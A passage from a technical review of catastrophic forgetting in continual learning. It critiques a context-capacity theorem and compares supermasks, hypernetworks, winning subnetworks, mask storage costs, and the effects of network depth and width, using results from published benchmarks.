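The first step of the proof is that a system without enough information about the task will sometimes produce weights meant for a different task. The proof then assumes that such weights do no better than chance. This assumption is false whenever one set of weights suits several tasks, as in the two-weight model from the first section.

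In that model, $x_2$ can serve as a context signal, since it is 1 in task A and 0 in task B. The effective weight on $x_1$ is then $w_1 + w_2x_2$. Sequential training ends at $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0.5)$, which gives an effective weight of 1.5 in task A and 1 in task B. The effective weight therefore carries one full bit of information about the task, which is enough to tell two tasks apart, yet the model has forgotten task A. At $(1, 0)$, the model solves both tasks even though the effective weight is 1 in each and so carries no information about the task.

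The paper's own results also contradict the theorem. The theorem gives replay and CFlow a capacity of zero, so both should have lost about 97 points to forgetting, but they lost 12.5 and 6.1. Joint training contradicts it more clearly. Van de Ven and Tolias's jointly trained network reached 97.9% in the class-incremental setting without a context signal, because a picture of a 6 already shows that it belongs to the task with 6 and 7.

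The proof also contains a smaller algebraic error. For five tasks and no context, its inequality gives a minimum of 66% of $F_{\max}$. The paper reaches 100% by dropping a term of −1 and says this tightens the bound, but the stronger bound doesn't follow, and even a random guess at the task would be right one time in five.

A context signal is necessary when tasks conflict, as with the reversed labels in Ibrahim's circuits, but most continual learning benchmarks don't include conflicting tasks.

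A channel that can identify many tasks also doesn't guarantee room for their solutions. The hypernetwork's 64-number channel could distinguish about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ tasks by the paper's estimate, while its weights store about 13 million bits at 32 bits each. Under another theorem in the paper, parameters that hold $C$ bits can retain at most $C/R$ independent tasks if each task needs $R$ bits. That limit also applies to a hypernetwork's weights.

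### Supermasks over random weights

Stronger evidence for the third view comes from systems that learn their tasks in sequence. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, avoided forgetting by never training the weights. They fixed each weight in a layer at $+a$ or $-a$, chosen at random. For each task, the method learns a supermask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some connections and switches off the rest.

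To learn a mask, the method gives each connection an adjustable score. In the experiments on MNIST, the mask keeps a connection if its score is above zero, and training changes only the scores. A network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible masks, and some of them turn even a network with random weights into a good classifier. Since each new task gets its own mask and the weights never change, learning a new task can't damage performance on an old one.

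If the task is known at test time, the network simply applies its mask. Otherwise it has to find the right one among $k$ stored masks. Wortsman and colleagues blend all the masks, each with a coefficient $\alpha_i$ that starts at $1/k$, and compute the output

$$p(\alpha) = f\big(x,\; W \odot (\alpha_1M_1 + \dots + \alpha_kM_k)\big)$$

where $W$ holds the random weights and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The correct mask should make the output confident, meaning that its entropy $H$ is low. The method therefore calculates how $H$ changes with each coefficient and picks the task for which

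$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

is largest. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas trying the masks separately would take $k$ passes through the network. A slower version discards the worse half of the masks at each step, so it needs about 12 steps for 2,500 tasks. Adding output units that no class uses makes the choice more accurate. Training pushes these units down for each mask's own task, so a high value suggests that the mask is wrong.

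With this method, a single network learned 2,500 Permuted MNIST tasks without forgetting and could infer the task from a single image. The network was LeNet 300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Identifying both the pixel shuffle and the digit meant choosing among 25,000 classes. In a test with 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.9%. Wortsman and colleagues compare this with 33.9% for a version of elastic weight consolidation after only ten tasks.

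The method also worked when nothing marked the boundaries between tasks during training. Every 100 batches, the network checked whether any stored mask stood out as a match for the current data, and started a new mask if none did. It again learned thousands of tasks, although accuracy dipped at the end because the experiment allowed only 2,500 masks.

Random shuffles are easy to tell apart. The method used 128 images and the halving procedure to infer which of 36 MNIST rotations, ten degrees apart, the images came from. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that inference fails on harder problems when the network is overconfident with the wrong mask. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) addresses this by combining supermasks with training that helps each subnetwork recognise data from outside its task.

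### Hypernetworks trained in sequence

*Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019) trained a hypernetwork on one task at a time. Each task has an embedding, a short list of numbers that the hypernetwork converts into a full set of weights for a target network. The target network classifies the images. Training on a task adjusts both its embedding and the hypernetwork, and afterwards the embedding stays fixed.

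New training could still change the weights that the hypernetwork produces for old embeddings. To prevent this, von Oswald and colleagues keep a copy of the hypernetwork from before the new task and penalise any difference in its outputs. In simplified form, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\lVert h(e_t;\phi_{\text{old}})-h(e_t;\phi)\right\rVert^2$$

where $h(e_t;\phi)$ is the set of target weights for embedding $e_t$, $\phi$ holds the hypernetwork's own weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no old images, because preserving a task's weights preserves all its predictions.

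Von Oswald and colleagues' hypernetwork produces the target network's weights in chunks, because a hypernetwork that output millions of weights at once would be enormous. A second embedding indicates which chunk to produce. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) attributes the savings of hypernetworks to this kind of sharing across layers and tasks. For ten Permuted MNIST tasks, the hypernetwork had 2,029,931 weights, including 24 embedding numbers per task, and its target network had 2,126,100.

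It averaged 97.6% on these tasks when given the task's identity, and 91.8% in the class-incremental setting, where it had to select the embedding that gave the most confident output. On Split MNIST the corresponding figures were 99.8% and 69.5%. The stored solutions were almost perfectly accurate with the right embedding, so most of the errors on Split MNIST came from selecting the wrong one. This is the best support for the third view in these experiments, because the amount of stored knowledge was much the same in both cases.

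A hypernetwork about as large as its target network showed very little forgetting across 100 Permuted MNIST tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues shrank the hypernetwork in the ten-task experiment, accuracy stayed roughly steady over a wide range of sizes but then dropped.

They also trained a hypernetwork to produce a ResNet-32, first for CIFAR-10 and then for groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. The hypernetwork forgot almost nothing when trained with the penalty, but a great deal without it. Both versions generated weights from task embeddings in the same way, so the training method made the difference. This contradicts the slogan of *Context Channel Capacity*, whose own hypernetwork avoided forgetting because it was trained on every task together.

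### What the masks cost

Supermasks need no trained weights, and the random weights don't have to be stored because a computer can regenerate them from a single seed number. But each task's mask does have to be stored. A simple mask uses one bit per weight, while an ordinary weight uses 32 bits, so each task adds 1/32 of the size of the network. After 32 tasks, the masks take up as much space as a second network. The table applies this calculation to the networks from the first section, assuming every parameter is masked.

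| | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 61,706 | about 11 million |
| Network at 32 bits per parameter | 247 kB | 44 MB |
| One mask | 7.7 kB | 1.4 MB |
| 32 masks | 247 kB | 44 MB |
| 100 masks | 771 kB | 138 MB |
| 2,500 masks | 19 MB | 3.4 GB |

Masks that keep few connections take less space, because listing those connections takes fewer bits than storing one bit for every weight. Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes and used a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with task identity given. Storing the 100 masks at one bit per weight would have taken about 320 MB. With sparse masks, the total was 195 MB at 89.6% accuracy, or 65.5 MB at 86.4%. Separate networks reached 92.6% but took 10.2 GB.

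Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network of fixed size, using masks that switch off whole units instead of single connections. For a network with 400 hidden units, such as LeNet 300-100, the Hopfield network would also have 400 units. At the limit of 0.138 patterns per unit, it could store about 55 random masks with a few errors each. Fixed storage therefore limits the number of masks again, though the exact limit would differ for masks that aren't random.

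### Winning subnetworks

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, combined masks with trained weights. Every weight has a score, and each task's subnetwork consists of the weights with the top $c$ per cent of scores in each layer. Training adjusts the scores and weights together, but changes only weights that no earlier task has selected. As in PackNet, old weights stay frozen, but training on a new task can select which of them to reuse.

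Switching a weight on or off is an abrupt step, so the gradient with respect to its score is zero almost everywhere. The method ignores the step when it calculates the gradient, which lets ordinary training adjust the scores.

Kang and colleagues measure the storage as a share of one full network:

$$\text{CAP} = (1-S) + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,T}{32}$$

The first term is the share of weights that at least one task uses, and $S$ is the share that no task uses. The second is the storage for $T$ masks, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of their size that compression removes. Huffman coding, which gives frequent patterns shorter codes, removed about 78%, so each task's mask takes 0.22/32, or 0.7%, of the storage of a full network. At that rate, about 145 masks would take as much storage as a full network.

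They tested this on 100 tasks of 12 handwritten characters each, from the Omniglot dataset, using a variant of LeNet with a separate head for each task.

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage, as a share of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 82.1% | 10,000% |
| Joint training | 81.2% | 100% |
| Sequential, no protection | 44.5% | 100% |
| PackNet | 30.7% | 399% |
| Supermasks | 58.1% | 407% |
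| Winning subnetworks, 5% of weights per task | 87.3% | 80% |
| Winning subnetworks, 50% of weights per task | 79.8% | 121% |

With 5% of the weights per task, the method was more accurate than separate networks and took up less space than one ordinary network. By the formula, the masks account for 69 of the 80 percentage points and the weights for only 11. Supermasks were 24 percentage points less accurate than separate networks even when the task was known. A small random network may not contain a good enough subnetwork for every task, so the size and training of the weights still matter.

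The 407% storage figure for supermasks apparently includes random weights that don't need storing, since uncompressed masks for 100 tasks take up only 312.5% of a network. A fixed compression rate of 78% is also optimistic for some masks. Unless the masks resemble one another, lossless coding needs at least 0.29 bits per weight when each mask keeps 5% of the weights, and a full bit when each keeps half.

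These results depend on knowing the task. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, combined a variant of winning subnetworks with the one-step inference from supermasks. They report that the combined method identified every task correctly in sequences of five or ten tasks on ResNet-18.

The number of tasks a network can learn need not depend on how many weights are trained, since the network that learned 2,500 tasks trained none of its weights. Its storage grew with every task. With the 500 output units used there, LeNet 300-100 has 315,200 weights, so 2,500 one-bit masks take up 98.5 MB, or 78 times as much as the network would at 32 bits per weight. The same space could hold a separate network of 9,850 weights for each task, enough for one hidden layer of 12 units. The linear growth in mask storage also matches the worst-case memory bound of Chen and colleagues. A hypernetwork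 adds far less per task, but its fixed number of weights must produce every solution. A fair comparison of how many tasks networks of a given size can hold therefore has to count masks, embeddings and output heads toward that size.

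## The effect of depth, from LeNet-5 to ResNet-18

LeNet-5 has five layers of trainable weights and ResNet-18 has 18. An experimenter could compare how many tasks they hold by training both on the same sequence and adding tasks until each fell below a set accuracy. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a fixed number of tasks, replacing LeNet-5 with a network that had three convolutional layers and about five times as many parameters. They trained each network on 20 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with a separate head for each task and no protection against forgetting, and tuned the training settings separately for each network.

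| Network | Parameters | Learning accuracy | Forgetting, in points | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | 0.3 million | 74.1% | 12.6 | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 74.9% | 36.8 | 45.0% |

The two networks learned new tasks about equally well, but ResNet-18 forgot almost three times as much. If the required average is 60%, the small network can meet it across all 20 tasks, but ResNet-18 can't. Residual networks were ahead over the first few tasks, but simple convolutional networks overtook them as the sequence got longer.

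The effect of depth also depended on the difficulty of the tasks. On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes, a network with six convolutional layers averaged 63.3% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for ResNet-34 and 66.1% for ResNet-50. The residual networks still forgot far more (17 to 19 points, compared with 5), but they learned each task so much better that this roughly made up for the forgetting.

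### LeNet and ResNet-18 in separate experiments

Saha and colleagues trained versions of both networks with Gradient Projection Memory, but on different tasks. Their widened LeNet-5 averaged 57.7% accuracy on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100. The slimmed ResNet-18 averaged 91.2% on five dissimilar datasets, compared with 91.5% for joint training.

The 33-point difference doesn't show which network is better, because their tasks were so different. The five datasets included MNIST, which is easy, and even the smallest had 16,011 training images. Each LeNet task had about 2,400 training images of five related classes that are hard to tell apart, such as five kinds of flower. Training a separate LeNet for each task raised the score only slightly, so forgetting explains little of the low score.

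The slimmed ResNet-18 also learned 20 tasks from miniImageNet, with the same number of classes and training images per task as the LeNet tasks. It averaged 60.4%, compared with 69.5% for joint training. This setup is closer to the LeNet one, but the images were 84 pixels wide instead of 32, the classes within a task weren't chosen to be similar, and the network made ten passes through each task's data instead of up to 50. The reference score also comes from joint training, whereas LeNet's comes from separate networks.

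The networks' names are also a poor guide to their size. With the usual 5×5 filters and no padding at the edges of the image, the widened LeNet-5 would have about 1.4 million weights, while the slimmed ResNet-18 has roughly a million.

### Differences other than depth

Replacing LeNet-5 with ResNet-18 changes the parameter count, width, skip connections, normalisation, pooling and often the input size. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed several of these one at a time on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. They started from a wider version of the three-layer network, with 2.3 million parameters.

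| Change to the three-layer network | Average accuracy | Forgetting, in points | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 8.7 | 73.4% |
| Skip connections | 68.2% | 8.9 | 73.8% |
| Batch normalisation | 74.0% | 8.1 | 80.2% |
| Max pooling | 74.4% | 9.3 | 79.9% |
| Global average pooling | 60.1% | 14.3 | 76.9% |
| Three more convolutional layers | 62.9% | 12.4 | – |

Skip connections made no measurable difference, though they are of little use in a three-layer network. Batch normalisation and max pooling each raised average accuracy by about six points, mostly because the network learned the tasks better in the first place. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images, and max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

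The benefit of batch normalisation depends on the data. In Permuted MNIST, each new shuffle of the pixels changes the statistics that batch normalisation relies on, and adding it to a fully connected network increased forgetting.

Adding three convolutional layers more than doubled the parameter count but lowered average accuracy by five points. Learning accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.7%, so the drop came from forgetting.

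Global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its average over the whole image, cut the number of features passed to each head from 8,192 to 512. This lowered average accuracy after learning the 20 tasks in sequence even more, by eight points. Yet joint accuracy, which comes from learning all the tasks together, rose by more than three points.

To test whether the smaller number of features was responsible, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the last convolutional layer 16 times as many channels, which restored the 8,192 features after pooling. Forgetting fell to 5.2 points and average accuracy rose to 73.6%. This supports their explanation, but the enlarged network had 32.3 million parameters, so its size may also have helped.

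ResNet-18 ends with global average pooling, and removing it had a large effect:

| ResNet-18 | Parameters | Learning accuracy | Forgetting, in points | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With global average pooling | 11.2 million | 74.9% | 36.8 | 45.0% |
| Without it | 11.9 million | 74.2% | 11.2 | 67.4% |

Removing the pooling alone worked about as well as keeping it and retraining on 1,000 stored examples, and at least as well as elastic weight consolidation. The extra parameters are in the heads. Without pooling, the final map of 4×4 positions with 512 channels gives 8,192 features, so the 20 heads need about 819,000 weights instead of 51,000.

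With pooling, ResNet-18 scored 17 points below the 0.3-million-parameter network, but without pooling it scored higher. Its depth was the same in both cases, so depth can't have caused most of that deficit. Without pooling, ResNet-18 passes 8,192 features to each head, as does the three-layer network with 2.3 million parameters, and their averages were almost the same (67.4% and 68.1%). However, ResNet-18 has batch normalisation, and the three-layer network reached 74.0% when batch normalisation was added. Depth could explain the remaining gap of about seven points, although the two networks still differ in other ways.

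Removing the final average pooling can help only if the last block's output has more than one position to average, which depends on the image size. ResNet-18's original first layer and early pooling step suit images 224 pixels wide, and would shrink a 32-pixel image to a single position by the last block. The version adapted to small images keeps a 4×4 map.

On ImageNet, Mirzadeh and colleagues averaged over 4×4 patches because removing the pooling entirely would have made the heads very large. ResNet-34's forgetting fell from 17.3 to 4.2 points, but its learning accuracy also fell, from 78.4% to 70.2%. Average accuracy rose by only about three points.

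### Four networks on ten Tiny ImageNet tasks

De Lange and colleagues tested depth and width with 11 continual learning methods. Their four networks follow VGG, an older design that stacks 3×3 convolutional layers without skip connections. Each has four max pooling steps and two fully connected layers before the heads. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks of 20 classes each, in random order, with forgetting in brackets.

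| | Small | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Channels in the last of them | 128 | 256 | 512 | 256 |
| Parameters | 0.6 million | 3.5 million | 9.0 million | 6.6 million |
| Joint training | 57.0% | 55.7% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Finetuning (no protection) | 16.3% (34.8) | 21.3% (26.9) | 25.3% (24.2) | 20.8% (20.6) |
| PackNet | 46.7% (0.0) | 49.1% (0.0) | 47.6% (0.0) | 35.5% (0.0) |
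| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.1% (0.9) | 42.4% (7.5) | 31.1% (17.1) | 29.1% (7.9) |

The wide network averaged about 11 points higher than the deep one across all the methods and three task orders. De Lange and colleagues matched the two on convolutional parameters, with 4.5 million in the wide network and 4.3 million in the deep one. But the wide network has nearly twice as many parameters in its fully connected layers, because those layers receive 8,192 features, compared with 4,096 in the deep network.

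The base network is a better comparison for the deep network because the two differ only in the number of convolutional layers and the parameters these add. They have the same number of channels at each stage and identical fully connected layers. The deep network was worse than the base network by 14 points with PackNet, 13 with elastic weight consolidation and 5 in joint training, but by only half a point with no protection against forgetting.

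Greater forgetting doesn't explain these differences. With ten tasks, learning accuracy (the average accuracy just after learning each task) equals final average accuracy plus nine tenths of average forgetting. By this calculation, the unprotected deep network had a learning accuracy of about 39%, compared with 46% for the base network and 47% for the wide one. It then lost fewer percentage points than either. Measured as a share of accuracy above the 5% expected from guessing, the loss was about 60% for the deep network, 66% for the base network and 57% for the wide network.

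The deep network did poorly mainly because it failed to learn the tasks well in the first place. PackNet forgets nothing, so its whole deficit came from poor learning. This deficit was much larger than in joint training, perhaps because PackNet learned from only 8,000 images at a time and with a shrinking share of the weights. HAT also did badly in the deep network, where it allocated capacity unevenly.

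With elastic weight consolidation, the wide network learned its tasks to about 47% accuracy and then lost 17 points to forgetting, while the deep network learned them to 36% and lost 8. The deep network's lower forgetting nearly offset its weaker learning, and the two finished only two points apart.

Overfitting partly explains why the deep network was less accurate than the wide one. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off randomly chosen units during training, here half the units in the fully connected layers. It raised the deep network's joint accuracy to 59.6% and the wide network's to 62.3%, which cut the gap from six points to three. With PackNet, the wide network still led by ten points.

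Dropout also raised the deep network's forgetting under unprotected training from 20.6 to 27.3 points, about the same as in the base and wide networks with dropout. Without dropout, the deep network had evidently forgotten little because it had learned little.

De Lange and colleagues conclude that very deep networks are poorly suited to continual learning, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, that a deep network without skip connections learns poorly when it starts from random weights and is trained on one small task at a time. Without protection against forgetting, the wide network did not always outperform the deep one. When the tasks ran from easy to hard, the deep network averaged 23.9% accuracy and the wide one 19.7%.

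### Depth in residual networks

Residual networks use skip connections and batch normalisation, which make deep networks easier to train, so they offer a better test of whether depth itself causes forgetting. In their earlier study of width, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared wide residual networks, which multiply the standard number of channels in each layer. They used 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 and kept parameter counts roughly equal within each group of networks.

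| Layers | Width multiple | Parameters | Joint accuracy | Average accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.7 million | 83.4% | 53.8% | 33.8 |
| 28 | 2 | 1.6 million | 83.6% | 46.6% | 37.1 |
| | | | | | |
| 10 | 8 | 3.7 million | 84.8% | 59.7% | 29.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.2 million | 85.1% | 50.1% | 37.0 |
| 28 | 3 | 3.6 million | 84.7% | 49.4% | 36.2 |

Within each group, joint accuracy was almost the same at every depth, so the deeper networks could represent all 20 tasks and learn them together. But when they learned the tasks in sequence, they finished 7 to 10 points below the shallower ones. De Lange and colleagues' deep network, by contrast, was also worse in joint training.

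At a fixed parameter count, a deeper network must have narrower layers, so these gaps combine the effects of depth and width. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied depth at a fixed width:

| Network | Shallowest | Deeper | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, width 2 (10, 16 and 28 layers) | 50.5% | 44.6% | 46.6% |
| Wide residual network, width 10 (10, 16 and 28 layers) | 56.8% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
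| ResNet (18 and 34 layers) | 45.0% | – | 44.8% |
| Vision transformer (2 and 4 layers) | 56.4% | – | 51.7% |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The shallowest network did best in every row. Most of the decline in the wide residual networks came between 10 and 16 layers, and doubling the depth of ResNet-18 made almost no difference. Repeated runs of these residual networks typically varied by two or three points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

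The effect was also small in fully connected networks on the five tasks of Rotated MNIST. Going from two layers to eight lowered average accuracy from 70.8% to 68.9% with 128 units per layer, and from 71.1% to 70.4% with 256.

Depth made even less difference when the training method prevented most of the forgetting. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) used a method that needs no images from earlier tasks. Before each new task, the method records the old heads' outputs on the new task's images, then penalises changes in those outputs during training.

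| Network | Parameters before the heads | 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 | 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like, 5 layers | 6.50 million | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.47 million | 75.6% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-62 | 0.95 million | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 1.08 million | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-20, five times as wide | 6.71 million | 79.4% | 72.6% |

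Tripling the depth of ResNet-20 changed its accuracy by at most a point, while widening it improved accuracy on both benchmarks. Forgetting stayed between two and five points in all these networks. ResNet-20 also did at least as well as the AlexNet-like network, which is much shallower and has 24 times as many parameters. A modestly deep network can therefore use its parameters efficiently when training includes protection against forgetting. Without its heads, ResNet-20 is about four times the size of LeNet-5, and it averaged more than 70% accuracy on 40 tasks.

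These results may not extend to other methods. Oren and Wolf found that elastic weight consolidation, HAT and incremental moment matching (which merges the weights learned for different tasks) all did poorly on the widest of these networks. They suspect batch normalisation is the cause, because its statistics shift between tasks. A penalty on outputs may be less affected by this shift than a penalty on weights.

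*How does model size impact catastrophic forgetting in online continual learning?*, a student project, found that larger residual networks were less accurate. The networks learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time in a single pass through the data, retraining on some stored examples. They had to classify each image among all the classes seen so far. Final accuracy was 37.1% for ResNet-18, 35.7% for ResNet-34 and 30.4% for ResNet-50.

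A slimmed ResNet-18 reached 53.6%, although it was as deep as the full version. Depth therefore can't explain the largest difference in the project. ResNet-34 also had the least forgetting on the project's main measure, so the larger networks may have learned too little in one pass.

### Why depth might increase forgetting

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that depth increases forgetting because it can enlarge the gradients in the early layers. Let $h_l$ be the output of layer $l$ in a network of $K$ layers, and let $\Lambda_i$ be the largest factor by which the weights of layer $i$ can stretch a vector. For a network with ordinary rectified units, which replace negative values with zero, the gradient of the loss $L$ satisfies

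$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l} \right\rVert \le \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_K} \right\rVert \,\Lambda_{l+1}\Lambda_{l+2}\cdots\Lambda_K$$

If every $\Lambda_i$ is above 1, as it was in their networks, each extra layer raises this limit. Larger gradients can move the early weights further from values that suited the old tasks.

On Rotated MNIST, the first-layer gradient during the fifth task was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one. Growth by a factor of 1.2 for each of the six extra layers would produce this, since 1.2⁶ is about 3. But the formula gives only an upper limit, which the actual gradient may never approach. It also leaves out normalisation and skip connections, so it may not describe ResNet-18.

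Depth may help a network learn new tasks, while width may help it keep old ones. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) cites research that found this trade-off between plasticity and stability at equal parameter counts.

The results from *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* support the claim about stability better than the claim about plasticity. Doubling the depth of the vision transformer raised learning accuracy from 68.1% to 71.4%. Doubling the depth of one convolutional network raised it by about one percentage point, but doing the same to a wider one lowered it by about a point. Learning accuracy varied by five to eight points between runs of these networks, partly because each run grouped the classes differently, so none of these changes is clear evidence about how depth affects plasticity.

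### Which layers forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the early layers of image classifiers changed less than the later ones when the networks learned a second task. This suggests that large gradients in the early layers don't cause most of the forgetting. The researchers trained several kinds of convolutional network, including ResNets, on pairs of tasks such as two halves of CIFAR-10. When they froze the earliest layers after the first task and trained only the rest on the second, accuracy on the second task barely fell, so the early features from the first task were good enough for both.

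They also found that after ordinary training on the second task, the early layers responded to first-task images much as before, while the later layers responded very differently. Resetting the later layers to their old weights substantially improved accuracy on the first task.

A further measurement showed what had happened in the later layers. For two sets of images, let the columns of $V$ and $U$ be the $k$ perpendicular directions along which a layer's responses vary most. Their overlap is

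$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert V^{\top}U\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space, 0 if they are perpendicular, and ½ if two planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. After training on the second task, the later layers' responses to first-task images overlapped more with the directions for the second task than with the old directions for the first.

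Methods that reduce forgetting made the later layers more stable, but in different ways. With replay, which retrains on stored examples, the network represented the two tasks in nearly perpendicular directions. Elastic weight consolidation and a similar method, synaptic intelligence, encouraged the network to reuse features across tasks, even in the last layers. Replay may therefore fill a narrow final layer sooner, though Ramasesh and colleagues used only two tasks and didn't test this.

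The two accounts may apply to different kinds of task. Both halves of CIFAR-10 are natural photographs, so the same edges and colours are useful in each. Rotating a digit changes the position and direction of its edges, which may force the early layers to change. Forgetting in the later layers is also consistent with the large effect of removing ResNet-18's final pooling, a change that affects only how the last block's output is passed to the heads.

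If early features are reusable, a deep network could keep them fixed and train only its later layers. Iordache and colleagues tested how the number of trainable layers affects forgetting. They trained the last one, two, three or six of ResNet-18's eight blocks, or all of them, and kept the other blocks frozen throughout. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and each of four MNIST-style datasets into five, and used five continual learning methods and 11 task orders.

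With Learning without Forgetting on Fashion-MNIST, gradient size and forgetting both increased with the number of trainable blocks. Most other methods followed broadly the same pattern, with some exceptions at intermediate depths. The last two blocks contain three quarters of ResNet-18's convolutional weights, so training the other six as well adds relatively few. Forgetting still increased as those blocks were added, which suggests that the position of the trainable weights matters as well as their number, since a change in an early block alters the input to every later block.

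Iordache and colleagues froze blocks at their random initial weights, so these blocks never learned any features, unlike layers frozen after the first task. They also used the same training settings for every depth, which may have suited some depths better than others.

The number of trainable blocks also changed which methods did best. Iordache and colleagues compared the rankings of methods at different numbers of trainable blocks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Five methods form ten pairs, so changing the number of trainable blocks reversed the order of between one and three pairs on average. The rankings differed most between training very few blocks and training the whole network. A method that does best on a shallow network, or on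 one with most of its layers frozen, may therefore not be the best for a fully trained ResNet-18.

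## Why wider networks forget less

Widening a network adds parameters and also changes how far training moves each weight. Wider networks could therefore forget less because they have more room for the tasks, or because training on a new task makes smaller changes to the features that earlier tasks use.

Mirzadeh and colleagues varied network width without using any method to reduce forgetting. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on the five tasks of Rotated MNIST, and a ten-layer wide residual network on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, with a separate head for each task. They tuned the training settings for every width.

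| Benchmark and width | Joint accuracy | Learning accuracy | Forgetting, in points | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 32 units per layer | 91.2% | 95.5% | 36.9 | 65.9% |
| Rotated MNIST, 128 units | 93.4% | 96.0% | 31.5 | 70.8% |
| Rotated MNIST, 512 units | 94.1% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 72.6% |
| Rotated MNIST, 2,048 units | 94.0% | 96.6% | 26.7 | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard width | 81.4% | 81.1% | 37.3 | 47.1% |
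| CIFAR-100, twice as wide | 83.6% | 82.9% | 34.9 | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100, eight times as wide | 84.8% | 87.5% | 29.4 | 59.7% |

The narrowest networks reached 91.2% on Rotated MNIST and 81.4% on CIFAR-100 in joint training, so limited capacity wasn't their main problem. Widening them raised joint accuracy by only about three points, but raised average accuracy after sequential training by 9 points on Rotated MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of the gain on Rotated MNIST came from less forgetting, while about half of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from learning each task better in the first place.

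The 2,048-unit network has 5.8 million parameters, about 220 times as many as the 32-unit one, but its average accuracy was still 19 points below its joint accuracy. Widening a network also reduced forgetting further when combined with other methods. When Mirzadeh and colleagues also retrained on 100 stored examples from CIFAR-100, the eightfold increase in width cut forgetting from 24.7 to 18.8 points.

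On Rotated MNIST, most of the benefit of width came from the first layer. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units forgot 37.2 points, and one with 1,024 units in all three forgot 27.8. Widening only the first layer to 1,024 units cut forgetting to 29.8, while widening only the second left it at 36.9 and widening only the third left it at 37.2.

The first layer takes 784 pixels as input, so widening it adds far more parameters than widening the others. But the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the pattern. A network with layers of 256, 256 and 1,024 units had 540,000 parameters and forgot 33.6 points, slightly more than a network with 256 units in every layer and 335,000 parameters. The wider last layer should have helped if the network had been short of free directions just before the output. Rotation changes the pixels that reach the first layer, which may be why that layer's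 width mattered most.

### Lazy training

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in how the weights change. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, which reduces the damage each training step does to earlier tasks. The weights also stayed closer, relative to their size, to the solution for the first task. Making a network deeper did not keep its weights closer to that solution.

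To see why a wide network can learn with small changes, take the model with one hidden unit from the section on interference and give it $N$ hidden units. Its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,(u_{i1}x_1+u_{i2}x_2)$$

and every weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random. Suppose the new task requires the output for the input (0, 1) to change by 1. Gradient descent spreads this change over all the output weights $v_i$ and all the input weights $u_{i2}$, and each needs to change by only about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. That is 0.05 with 100 hidden units and 0.005 with 10,000.

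The old task's input is (1, 0), so its output depends on the same output weights. The changes to these weights have random signs relative to the weights $u_{i1}$, so their effects on the old output mostly cancel. That output also typically shifts by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which is 0.05 with 100 units and 0.005 with 10,000. Hinton and colleagues expected this cancellation in 1986.

Training is called lazy when the hidden features barely change, as in this case, and rich when they change substantially. In the lazy limit, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its outputs at the start of training. The inner products of those gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed during training in this limit. The formula for linear models in the section on interference therefore also gives how much a lazy network forgets.

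Lazy training does not prevent all forgetting. The cancellation works in the example because the two inputs are perpendicular. If they are 45 degrees apart, changing the new output by 1 shifts the old output by about 0.71, no matter how many hidden units the network has. Extra width removes accidental overlap between tasks but not the overlap in their inputs.

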